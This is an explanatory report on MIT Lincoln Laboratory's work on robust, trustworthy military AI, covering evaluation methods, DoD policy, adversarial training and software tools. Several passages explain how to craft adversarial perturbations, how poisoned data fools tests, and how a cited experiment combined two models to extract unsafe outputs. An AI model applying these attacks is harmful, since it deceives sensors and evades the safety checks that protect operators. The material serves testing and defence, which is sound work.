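# MIT Lincoln Laboratory's research on robust, trustworthy and responsible AI for military use

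## The laboratory and how it defines trustworthy military AI

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a research center in Lexington, Massachusetts, that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US government. It works mainly for the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also been called the Department of War since 2025. Its staff work on radar, missile defense, satellite communications, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since about 2020, some of them have published advice, software and experiments on how a military user could tell whether an AI system deserves trust.

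### A research center that does not manufacture

The Air Force, Army and Navy signed the laboratory's founding charter in July 1951, according to *Then and now* (Foy and Gaines, 2026), a history written for its 75th anniversary. The services wanted an air defense system that covered the whole continent, and they asked MIT to develop it. The laboratory is now a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays to do long-term technical work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as well. Federal rules bar such centers from competing with companies for normal government contracts, but give them access to plans and data that commercial suppliers usually don't see. The laboratory therefore advises, builds prototypes and tests them, and leaves production to industry. In a typical project, it helped develop the collision-avoidance system that commercial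 airliners worldwide have had to carry since the 1990s, the design of which drew on nearly 2,000 controlled near-miss flights.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering funds the AI work described here through an Air Force contract. The publications acknowledge this funding and state that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the Under Secretary's. The laboratory is therefore writing as an adviser to a client that wants to field the technology. Since 2019 the laboratory has also taken part in the Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, in which Air Force personnel, campus researchers and laboratory staff work on joint projects.

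The same publications are marked "approved for public release", the most permissive of the distribution statements that DoD puts on its technical documents. Other statements restrict a document to government staff or to contractors, and classified work is not public. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the laboratory's work is restricted or classified, so a topic's absence from the public record is only weak evidence that the laboratory does not study it. Work on a particular sensor or weapon is presumably the least likely to clear review, which would make general methods overrepresented in the public record.

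### Why trained models fail, and why armies should expect it

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers give it labeled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "tank", measure its error, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the error falls. The model's rule for separating trucks from tanks comes from whatever pattern in the examples reduced the error, not from a developer, so it can depend on the background or the lighting as easily as on the vehicle.

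An adversarial example exploits this. Given a model *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a perturbation *δ*, no larger than some small limit *ε*, for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) is no longer *y*. To find it, the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input in whatever direction raises the error, the reverse of training. A slide in *Managing the continuity of Human biases in AI SE applications* (Conrad and Perry, 2023) shows the standard illustration, a picture of a pig that a model labels correctly until someone adds a faint layer of optimized noise, and then labels "airliner". The same slide shows a physical version, in which a model reads "85 MPH", apparently from a doctored speed-limit sign.

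Distribution shift can occur without an attacker. A model's measured accuracy holds for data like its training data, but it may fall when the data differ, for example because it is night instead of day, the camera is new, or a class of object was missing from the training examples. Sensors also degrade, and Conrad and Perry list noise, distortion, blocked views and lost data as separate problems.

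Deception and unfamiliar conditions are more serious problems for armed forces than for a company that sorts holiday photographs. Military opponents have strong reasons to deceive sensors and long experience of doing so, for example with camouflage. Armed forces also fight in places, seasons and conditions that nobody chose in advance, against equipment of which they may have few pictures. Testing an AI system on familiar data will miss most of these problems.

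### Five principles and their present standing

DoD's own standard for AI comes from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department's leaders. Over 15 months the board consulted more than 100 experts, collected almost 200 pages of public comment and held a classified session to attack its own draft. The result, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of 2019, proposed five goals for combat and non-combat systems alike:

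- **Responsible.** People exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems.
- **Equitable.** DoD takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- **Traceable.** Technical experts understand how a system works and how its makers built it, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
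- **Reliable.** Each system has an explicit, well-defined domain of use, and DoD tests its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as the system lives.
- **Governable.** A system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it starts to escalate or otherwise misbehave.

The Secretary of Defense adopted principles under these five names in February 2020, with some changes of wording. DoD undertook to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had written "avoid". It also dropped the reference to outcomes. Under "reliable", it promised to test safety, security and effectiveness, but no longer named robustness, the property at the center of the laboratory's public work. Robustness is still relevant, because a model that fails on slightly unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to be effective, but an evaluator has to make that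 argument.

It is now unclear whether the principles still stand. On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, that states what "Responsible AI" now means. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees AI policy, to bring all existing guidance into line. The strategy does not mention the five principles. Its list of "blockers" to be removed includes test and evaluation, but not responsible AI or ethical considerations, as Defense One (2026) reported. For the laboratory's work, the inclusion of test and evaluation is arguably more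 serious than the inclusion of the other two would have been.

Later documents suggest that the DoD ethical principles remain in force on paper. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that Congress's Government Accountability Office published in October 2026, still describes Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles. It also notes that the department reaffirmed them in May 2021 and added six "tenets" for carrying them out. Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor any later order discussed here rescinds the principles. They have less force in practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the 2021 tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects. Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned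 with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. These results cannot be generalized to all 378 uses of AI that DoD has reported, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

In August 2025 DoD placed the Chief Digital and AI Office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also funds the laboratory's AI research. The January strategy directs the Under Secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the ethical principles are not in statute.

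In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons, a means for operators to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that such systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", though the year's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

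President Donald Trump introduced a second set of terms in a June 5 memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which required that military and intelligence AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It told agencies to give research on those properties priority and ordered standard methods for testing them within 120 days. The memorandum brings back robustness by name and defines it to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, whereas the innovation board had asked only for assurance within a defined domain. Controllability resembles "governable", and commanders remain accountable. No term really replaces "equitable". The memorandum treats bias as ideological bias, which is also the concern of the October 2026 purchasing guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" that Harper (2026) reported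 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The laboratory had committed itself to work on robustness and testing, and also on fairness and whether to use AI at all. It can still claim a mandate from senior leaders for robustness and testing, but work on fairness, or on whether to use AI, would find less support in current policy than in 2020.

### The 2021 response to NIST

In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on a planned framework for managing the risks of AI. Nine laboratory staff, including Kratkiewicz and Staheli, replied with *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which gives the fullest public account of what the laboratory thinks trustworthy AI involves.

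The paper recommends that planners establish whether AI suits the task at all before any design exists. They should ask whether privacy rules limit the training data, whether the system could discriminate against protected groups, whom it might harm, and who would be liable. They should also ask what would happen if the system made an error, whether by accident or because of an attacker, and what would happen if users trusted it too much or too little. The answers should yield requirements, which planners should revisit as the technology matures.

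From there the authors follow a system through its life. Developers should take compulsory training in responsible AI, on the model of the training that researchers need before they experiment on people, and should meet minimum standards of documentation. For testing, the authors complain that much academic practice is ad hoc and hard to compare, and they propose borrowing from older disciplines. One borrowed technique is metamorphic testing, which helps when nobody knows the right output for a given input but some relation between outputs ought to hold. A tiny change to an image, for example, should not swing the answer. Stress tests come in several kinds: against the disturbances likely in one particular deployment, against common ones such as noise and missing data, and as an open-ended search for any failure. (A longer report on evaluation from the same year works out the testing advice.)

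The paper acknowledges that ordinary testing fails when an adversary has slipped corrupted examples into the data from which developers draw both the training set and the test set. The model learns the corruption, and the test counts the resulting errors as correct. Cybersecurity has the same problem when an intruder is already inside the network while engineers record what normal traffic looks like. Systems that keep learning in use pose another problem, because developers cannot test in advance how they will behave after they change.

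After deployment, operators should watch for suspicious queries, shifts in the incoming data and falling performance. People should audit some of the system's decisions, or all of them where the stakes are high. A plan for failure should be in place before the system is first used. The plan might be to take the system offline, switch to a backup or keep using it under restrictions, and then to retrain it if bad data caused the failure.

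The authors argue that no single metric is enough. They want a suite of metrics covering the cost of mistakes "in dollars, lives, opportunities", fairness, calibration, the quality of the tests, and the speed of recovery from a breach. Some of these aims will conflict. A change that makes a model more robust, for example, may make it less fair or less private. The authors ask how such trade-offs should be settled but do not answer. Metrics would at least show decision-makers what the trade-offs are, provided that people outside machine learning can understand them.

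The tools they want include a standard interface through which testers can probe any system, a common set of attacks to replace each team's own, and a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities like the one security engineers keep for software. They concede that the catalogue would be harder to build. A software flaw is the same in every copy of the program, whereas a model's weakness may depend on its particular data and training. The laboratory has since released its own software in this area, the Responsible AI Toolbox.

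The response also treats the operator as part of the system, and therefore as a source of risk. Users may reject a good tool. An enemy may use deception or social engineering to target the operator's judgment instead of the model, and according to the response, little research had looked at the security of human-machine teams. Laboratory researchers later ran experiments to test what operators can in fact understand and check.

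The response ends by discussing the role of federally funded centers. It predicts that industry and universities will produce most new capabilities, and argues that centers like Lincoln Laboratory can assess these capabilities and develop them further before the government takes them over, host testbeds, and bring academics and the military together to discuss ethical use. The argument is reasonable, but the laboratory is recommending more work for centers like itself, and the response offers no evidence that they would do the job better than an independent test agency, for example.

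Two years later, a slide in Conrad and Perry's joint deck set the goal of "SAFER" AI for DoD, meaning safe, fair, resilient, ethical and robust. The slide carries Heidi Perry's initials and the laboratory's name, so the phrase belongs to the laboratory's half of the talk, but one slide is not enough to establish it as official doctrine. Another of Perry's slides places techniques along the life cycle. Many concern robustness, including robust training, natural and adversarial perturbations, and detectors for anomalies and drift. The only one that might address fairness is a measure of how diverse the data are. Nothing on that slide corresponds to "ethical", which appears elsewhere in the deck in a box with policy, safety and training.

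### Dependable is not the same as right

That unevenness is open to objection because a model can meet every technical demand in the NIST response and still be used in a strike that is unlawful or should not be made at all. A target-recognition model could have a low, known error rate, stable output under small perturbations, confidence that matches its accuracy and a way for its operator to switch it off, and it would work just as dependably if the order were bad.

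Kratkiewicz and colleagues have a partial reply, since they ask whether to use AI, and whom it might hurt, before any engineering. A team that took those questions seriously might decide to build nothing. Dependability also has moral weight of its own in war, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a model that confuses the two whenever the weather changes cannot help them do that.

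But the reply is limited. Its questions come from a general framework for civilian and military users and cover discrimination, liability, public opposition and damage to the government's reputation, but not the law of war. The framework does not specify which answers should stop a project, or who would have the authority to stop it. Nearly all the harm it proposes to measure comes from something going wrong, such as a misclassification, a breach or a side effect. The objection concerns cases where a weapon kills the person its operator meant to kill, which none of the proposed metrics would count as a harm.

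One can argue that this was never a question for engineers. The Defense Innovation Board took that view of its own principles, which it placed within existing military law, including legal review of new weapons and the duties of commanders. I think that division of labor is fair as long as someone else answers the question. The January 2026 strategy makes the engineers' part harder too. The Department of War now reviews the funding of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, so a planner who asks whether AI is appropriate, as the laboratory advised in 2021, has to justify answering no.

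## The 2021 recommendations for testing models before deployment

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) advise people who test DoD's models in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*. The three laboratory researchers begin by observing that, in many cases, the defense community did not follow the machine learning field's standard evaluation practices and so overestimated what its models could do. They name no programs and give no figures, so an outsider cannot judge how common the problem was. The report is an argument about method rather than an experiment, since its graphs are illustrative and plot no real model.

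### Developers, evaluators and operators

The report divides the work among three parties. A developer, often a defense contractor or a government laboratory, designs and trains the model. An evaluator, usually a government team or an independent body, decides whether the model meets its requirements. Operators, such as soldiers in the field, use the model and monitor its performance. A model can pass between developer and evaluator several times before the evaluator accepts it, and it returns to the developer if operators find it inadequate.

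Developers want their model to work in the field, but they also have a very strong reason to pass the evaluation, especially when they are competing, so the evaluator's choice of test shapes what they build. If evaluators measure only accuracy on a test set that developers already know, a model that has memorized it can beat one that would cope with real variation. If they announce a test on blurred images, every competitor has a reason to prepare for blur. Brown and colleagues also want evaluators to tell operators which conditions they tested, since soldiers have little other way of knowing when a good score no longer applies.

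### What a test score estimates

Training reduces a model's *in-sample error*, its error rate on the examples it learns from. DoD cares about the *out-of-sample error*, the error rate over the whole distribution of data that the model might encounter. For a model *f* and a distribution *D* of inputs *x* with correct labels *y*, this is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for a pair drawn at random from *D*. Nobody has all the data needed to compute it, so evaluators estimate it with the error rate on a test set, which should come from *D* and play no part in training.

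Developers make a similar estimate for themselves. They typically hold back 10–20% of the training data as validation data and choose the design with the lowest error on it. Choosing by training error would mislead them, because making a model more complex almost always improves its fit to the training data, even when it increases out-of-sample error.

In the report, a robust model has two properties. The first is *generalization*, which is good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The second is *robustness* in a narrower sense, which means that performance declines gradually as the data become less like the training data. The data may differ because individual inputs have small perturbations or corruptions (*sample uncertainty*) or because the distribution has shifted (*distribution uncertainty*), for example after an enemy changes its equipment.

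### Large, varied and unseen test sets

The report recommends large test sets because a small one can give a good or bad score by luck. Suppose a model answers 90% of the test examples correctly. (The numbers here and in later worked examples are invented.) With accuracy *p* and *n* independent examples, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 100 examples that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Making the standard error ten times smaller, 0.3 points, takes a hundred times as many examples, or 10,000. Two standard errors on each side of the score give a range for the true accuracy of about 84% to 96% with the small test and 89.4% to 90.6% with the large one.

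A large test set can still overstate a model's accuracy if its examples are all of one kind. Suppose the 10,000 images all show clear weather, the model's accuracy in fog is 60%, and 30% of missions take place in fog. Its accuracy in use is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, nine points below the test result. Adding more clear-weather images would make the evaluator more confident in the test result without correcting it. The report therefore recommends test data that vary in the target (size, color, material), the sensor (location, bandwidth, sensitivity) and the surroundings (clutter, time of day, weather), in the proportions that operators are likely to meet.

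Nobody knows those proportions for a future war, and Brown and colleagues concede that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. They advise evaluators to consult experts and intelligence, revise the test set as their understanding of the threat changes, and report a separate score for each condition. Reporting separate scores is probably the most useful advice, because a commander who sees 90% for clear weather and 60% for fog can check the forecast instead of relying on an estimate of how often fog occurs. But each condition then needs a large enough sample.

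The paper acknowledges that some programs have considered the cost of all this prohibitive. It responds that better computers keep making large datasets easier to develop and analyze, and that evaluators should weigh the expense against the benefit of better performance and lower uncertainty. The point about computers applies more to computation than to data collection, since a faster computer can't supply photographs of a rival's newest vehicle. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that a model learns whatever correlations the simulated data contain, that real scenes may not share them, and that neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which ones matter.

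When data are scarce, programs are also tempted to train on everything they have, including the test set, which inflates the score. Brown and colleagues consider test data no longer valid for testing once a developer has used them, and prefer a completely new set for each round. Otherwise the evaluator can give the developer the inputs without labels and score the answers, or obtain the model and test it privately. Private testing protects the data best, because a developer can learn from even unlabeled images which conditions to prepare for. A developer who submits many versions can also tune the model to the scores, so Brown and colleagues recommend varying the test set between rounds. They also recommend asking developers to predict their scores, because a large gap between prediction and result suggests that the model has overfitted.

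### Perturbed inputs and robustness curves

A model can do well on unseen data and still fail when an image is slightly blurred. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators perturb the test inputs by increasing amounts and plot a "robustness curve" of performance against the size of the change. The table gives two such curves for a program that requires 80% accuracy.

| Size of perturbation | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
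|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 95% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 90% |
| 2 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 58% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 77% |

Model A wins an ordinary test, which covers only the first row. If accuracy changes linearly between the rows, A falls below the requirement at a perturbation of about 1.7, while B stays above it until 3.5. The report advises DoD to prefer B because it performs acceptably over a much wider range of perturbations, despite making slightly more errors on clean data.

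That preference makes sense for a weapon that has to work in conditions its users can't control, but it doesn't hold in every case. In the table, A remains the better model up to a perturbation of 0.6. If nearly all real inputs fell below that size and no opponent interfered, choosing B would mean accepting extra errors on most days to avoid rare ones. The curve shows how many extra errors B makes at small perturbations. Whether B is still the better choice depends on how often large perturbations occur and how bad the failures would be, which the curve doesn't show.

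The horizontal axis needs a unit. For a rotated image, this can be the angle of rotation. For changes to pixels, a common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Evaluators may need several curves, since a model may tolerate rotation but not noise.

Testers can use random or worst-case perturbations. Random ones, such as sensor noise, show how a model performs on average. Worst-case ones are adversarial examples, which testers have to search for separately for each input. The report recommends measuring performance under both, and it encourages worst-case tests even where an attack is unlikely, because they may expose weaknesses that random noise misses. It describes the worst-case curve as a lower bound on performance, which is true only if the search finds the most damaging perturbations. If the search misses them, the model looks more robust than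 it is.

Brown and colleagues encourage defense evaluators to follow the lead of the machine learning community. But *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a journal for test professionals, argues that many of the research community's testing methods are inadequate for DoD programs because one organization develops the system and another tests it. For instance, the strongest searches for worst-case perturbations use the model's internal parameters, which a contractor may not hand over. An evaluator who wants to run this test has to secure access to the model in the contract.

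A more basic limit is that altering a data file may not reproduce any change in the physical world. A tester can add random noise to a recording, or ask a person to repeat a phrase in rooms with increasing background noise. Altering the recording is cheaper, but the paper acknowledges that a change in the measurements may be hard to relate to anything physical. A perturbation of size 2 in the table could correspond to light rain, a dirty lens or no real condition at all. The paper also recommends physical tests "when possible", but doesn't explain how an evaluator should combine the two kinds of result.

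### New sensors and new threats

The last recommendation concerns data from a different distribution, such as images from a new sensor with its own pattern of noise, or a threat that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. The horizontal axis of the robustness curve is then the distance between the original and new datasets. The report suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one measure of this distance. For a new distribution *P* and the original distribution *Q*, it is the average of log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over data drawn from *P*. It grows as the new data become less probable under *Q*. It is infinite for threats to which *Q* gives no probability, so it cannot rank such threats by distance. The report also allows measures designed by experts in the field, which evaluators will probably need for the cases that matter most in war.

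Evaluators must also decide how well a model has to perform. Brown and colleagues suggest a more lenient requirement when the new data are very different from the old. This is realistic about what models can do, but an opponent has a strong incentive to choose the conditions in which the requirement is lowest. The evaluator's duty to tell operators what a passing score covered is therefore especially important here.

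Even with a perfect curve, operators could read off an expected accuracy only if they knew how far the present input lies from the training data. The report calls the ability to detect outliers important but leaves it out of scope, along with models that adapt after deployment. Two years later, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the Air Force, found that AI models cannot robustly detect when data lie outside their training distribution. The shift may also be too slow to notice, as when dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images changes. The 2021 report recommends that operators monitor the model's performance and send it back if it performs poorly, but in combat they may learn the correct labels too late or not at all.

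### Later official guidance

In May 2024, DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office announced four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model alone, its integration into a larger system, its fit with the people who use it, and its operational performance. The 2021 report deals mainly with the model alone.

The February 2025 guidebook comes from the office of the laboratory's sponsor, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It is for government teams that test systems during development, and much of its advice is similar to that of Brown and colleagues. It advises testers to check that the data cover the conditions of use, keep independent test sets apart from the developers' own, and distinguish average from worst-case behavior. The guidebook goes further on poisoned data, mathematical proof that hazardous states cannot occur, and monitoring after deployment. It also defines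 robustness more strictly, requiring that a model avoid unacceptably poor performance "regardless of inputs or mission context", whereas the 2021 report recommends that performance decline gradually.

The guidebook is also more pessimistic about testing. Comprehensive testing of a conventional system relies on interpolating between test points and extrapolating beyond them. It concludes that such testing is no longer feasible for machine learning, which has no predictive theory to justify either step. The objection applies to robustness curves too. The claim that model B stays above 80% until 3.5 assumes that it doesn't fall below 80% between the rows of the table.

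The resemblance does not show that the laboratory's report influenced the guidebook. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense cites a 2022 laboratory paper on tools for responsible AI engineering, whose authors include Brown and Goodwin, and an acquisition guide from the Air Force–MIT accelerator, but not the 2021 report. Both documents cite the same earlier research on adversarial examples and common image corruptions, which could explain much of the overlap. *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems* (2022) does cite the report, but a citation does not show that any program changed its tests. No document discussed here connects the report to the 2024 frameworks.

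The guidebook offers guidance, while the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) implements policy and assigns responsibilities for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Programs usually reach those tests late, when a flaw in the training data is expensive to correct.

### Language models and agents

The 2021 report was written for models that take an input and return a label or another prediction. DoD now also wants agents, which combine a language model with memory, software tools and a control loop so that the model can take many steps toward a goal. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing". The guidebook's first release had mostly left generative AI for later releases.

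Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify the inputs and that the system stays the same until someone declares a change. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They ran no experiments on military agents and inferred most of the difficulties from how agents and test methods work. Classified programs may have solved problems that the public documents leave open.

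The argument for an independent evaluator with private test data still applies, and may be stronger for a commercial language model whose developer trained it on data that DoD cannot inspect. This lack of access also makes the advice on shifted data harder to follow, because evaluators cannot measure how much other data differs from training data they cannot see.

Large samples still help when testing an agent, but each of its steps affects the next, so an early mistake can cause many later calls to fail. Suppose that an agent makes 100 tool calls in each of 100 test missions and gets 90% of the 10,000 calls right. The earlier formula, which assumes that the calls are independent, gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the correlation between calls in the same mission is 0.1, the standard error is about 1 point. If all the calls in a mission succeed or fail together, it is 3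 points, as if the evaluator had only 100 examples. Evaluators therefore need many complete runs, including repeated runs of the same task, because an agent can take a different path each time.

Perturbation tests carry over less well. They rely on similar inputs producing similar outputs, but deleting the word "not" from an order is a tiny change that ought to reverse the response. Similar outputs can also differ greatly in their consequences. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A test that groups both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one could miss the dangerous proposal. Agents also choose some of their own inputs. If bad weather leads an agent to consult different databases, a tester who meant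 to vary only the weather has also changed the information the agent receives.

The hardest part is ensuring that the system in use still matches the one the evaluator tested. An agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea may pass its own inferences to the next watch along with the observations, and its behavior can change while its software version stays the same. One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, replay a sample of live inputs through it, and measure how far the fielded agent has diverged from it. This applies the 2021 report's concern about distribution shift to the agent's own memory as well as to the data.

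Testing each component separately is not enough either, because components that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied with less than 3% of such requests alone. The attacker chose that combination on purpose, so the 43% figure does not predict how often a command system would fail.

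Richard and colleagues conclude that evaluators can still support narrower claims: that an agent is fit for one defined role, that its intermediate steps are acceptable as well as its final answers, that software blocks specified actions, and that the agent's variation between runs stays within a measured range. They want the evidence for these claims to have an expiry date and an owner. Many of the methods they propose for gathering this evidence are new, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

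## Software and training methods for robust models

Evaluators need software that searches for damaging inputs to follow the 2021 recommendations, and if a model fails the test, its developer needs a way to train a better one. Laboratory researchers have published work on both. The search and the training use some of the same mathematics, which Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) describe in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*.

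### Searching over the model and over the input

Let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be a model's output for the input *x* when its parameters are *θ*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label *y*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where E stands for the average over the data:

min over *θ* of E[*L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*)]

With *θ* fixed, a worst-case robustness test looks for the perturbation *δ* that raises the loss most, within a set Δ of permitted changes (commonly all those up to some size *ε*):

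max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)

Adversarial training puts the second problem inside the first:

min over *θ* of E[max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

The developer finds a damaging perturbation for each example, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. The developer repeats both steps because the changed model is vulnerable to different perturbations.

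Suppose a model with two inputs computes the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ and answers "truck" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 5. The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a change of Euclidean size *ε* can lower the score by 5*ε*. The score reaches zero at *ε* = 1, where the input has become (0.4, −0.3), and any larger change can flip the answer. If the tester instead limits the change in each coordinate to *ε*, the worst change lowers both coordinates by *ε* and the score by 7*ε*, so the score reaches zero at *ε* = 5/7, or about 0.71. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to the original input, a change that also has length 1, leaves the score at 5, so tests with random noise can easily miss the weakness.

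For this model, the inner problem can be solved with a formula. Under an attack of Euclidean size 0.5, the worst-case score is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Adversarial training favors weights that keep worst-case scores on the correct side of zero. Deep networks have no such formula, and finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, so developers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the perturbation back into the permitted set if it has left, and repeats.

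### hydra-zen and the Responsible AI Toolbox

Comparing several models under several attacks takes many runs, and a team can easily lose track of which settings produced which result. The laboratory's hydra-zen library addresses this by extending Hydra, an open-source framework for configuring software. The library automatically generates a description of an application's settings, including default values that the developer never typed. Hydra saves the description as a readable text file beside the results, so another team can repeat the run from it. This is useful for DoD's "traceable" principle, though an auditor would still need the data and an account of where they came from.

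The second library, the rAI-toolbox, searches for perturbations. Soklaski and colleagues argue that earlier robustness libraries rely on research code, often specific to one dataset, and become hard to build on because they try to support several machine learning frameworks at once. The rAI-toolbox supports only PyTorch, a widely used framework. It treats a perturbation as an object with adjustable parameters, like a network, so any standard PyTorch optimizer can adjust them. Its central routine is a short loop, much like ordinary training, that perturbs the data, computes an objective, finds its gradient and updates the perturbation.

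That loop can serve different purposes. To make an adversarial example from a photograph, the researchers minimize the negative of the loss, which maximizes the loss itself. To see what a network has learned, they start from noise and minimize the loss for a chosen label such as "burrito", which gradually produces an image of what the network associates with burritos. Such images may not help people understand a model.

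For their main demonstration, Soklaski and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They took two existing networks, one standard and one adversarially trained on perturbations of Euclidean size 1, and attacked both with perturbations of size 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. hydra-zen launched the ten runs and recorded the settings of each, and the results gave a robustness curve for each network. The demonstration is evidence that such an experiment takes little code, but it doesn't measure how much time the tools save or how many mistakes they prevent.

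Bugs in attack software are a particular problem because they can weaken the attack and make a model look more robust than it is. To catch them, the toolbox uses property-based tests, which generate many varied inputs and check that a general rule holds for all of them. This applies the idea behind metamorphic testing to the tools themselves. One rule is that projection, the step that pulls a perturbation back into the permitted set, should give the same result when applied twice as when applied once. If the limit is Euclidean size 1, projection turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and a second projection should leave that unchanged.

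A faulty function that rescaled every perturbation to size exactly 1 would still pass this test, even though it would wrongly enlarge (0.3, 0.4), which was already within the limit. A second rule, that permitted perturbations must stay unchanged, would catch this error. The tests can only catch errors that break a rule the programmers thought to include.

The two libraries have not been maintained equally. As of September 2025, the newest hydra-zen release listed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) was version 0.14.0, from that March, which added support for recent versions of Python and other packages. The toolbox's newest version appears to be a pre-release with a 2023 copyright notice, described in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Responsible AI Toolbox* (2023). The laboratory still offers the toolbox, but teams that adopt it now will probably have to maintain it themselves.

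### Cheaper adversarial training

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each step of the inner search needs another forward and backward pass through the network. With ten-step PGD, each parameter update takes about eleven such passes instead of one. A single-step attack, which shifts every pixel by the full *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss, reduces the computation. But single-step training is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack and then loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones, often within one pass through the data.

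Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), two laboratory researchers, proposed a way to notice this and respond in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Frank-Wolfe is an optimization method from the 1950s. Suppose that each pixel may change by at most *ε*, so that the permitted perturbations form a box. At step *k* the method computes the gradient of the loss and picks the corner of the box that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. This corner is *ε* × sign(gradient). The method then moves part of the way there:

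new *δ* = (1 − *γ*) × old *δ* + *γ* × *ε* × sign(gradient)

The step size *γ* starts at 1 and shrinks, so the first step reaches a corner, and the final perturbation is a weighted average of all the corners chosen.

The perturbation is an average of the corners picked at each step, so its length shows how much those corners differ. Take two pixels and *ε* = 1. If both steps point to the corner (1, 1), the average is (1, 1), which has the maximum length, √2. If the second step instead goes halfway to (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), with length 1, or 71% of the maximum. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call this percentage the distortion. When it is high, the gradient's signs hardly changed during the attack, so the loss near the image is fairly smooth and extra steps would add little. Low distortion means that the loss is irregular, and a single-step attack may do much less damage than a stronger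 attack could.

The researchers checked this by training a network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. The network's resistance to ten-step PGD attacks peaked around the fifteenth pass through the data and began to collapse around the twenty-third, and distortion fell with it. A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack revealed the collapse even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time. Because the warning doesn't depend on a successful attack, it takes little computation.

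The training algorithm checks for the warning at the start of each pass through the data by running two-step attacks on a few batches and averaging their distortion. If the average is above a threshold, the algorithm halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the pass. Otherwise, it adds two steps, up to a maximum. The researchers also prove that, at high distortion, attacks with few steps and attacks with many steps lead to similar parameter updates. The proof assumes that the loss gradient changes smoothly, which deep networks don't guarantee.

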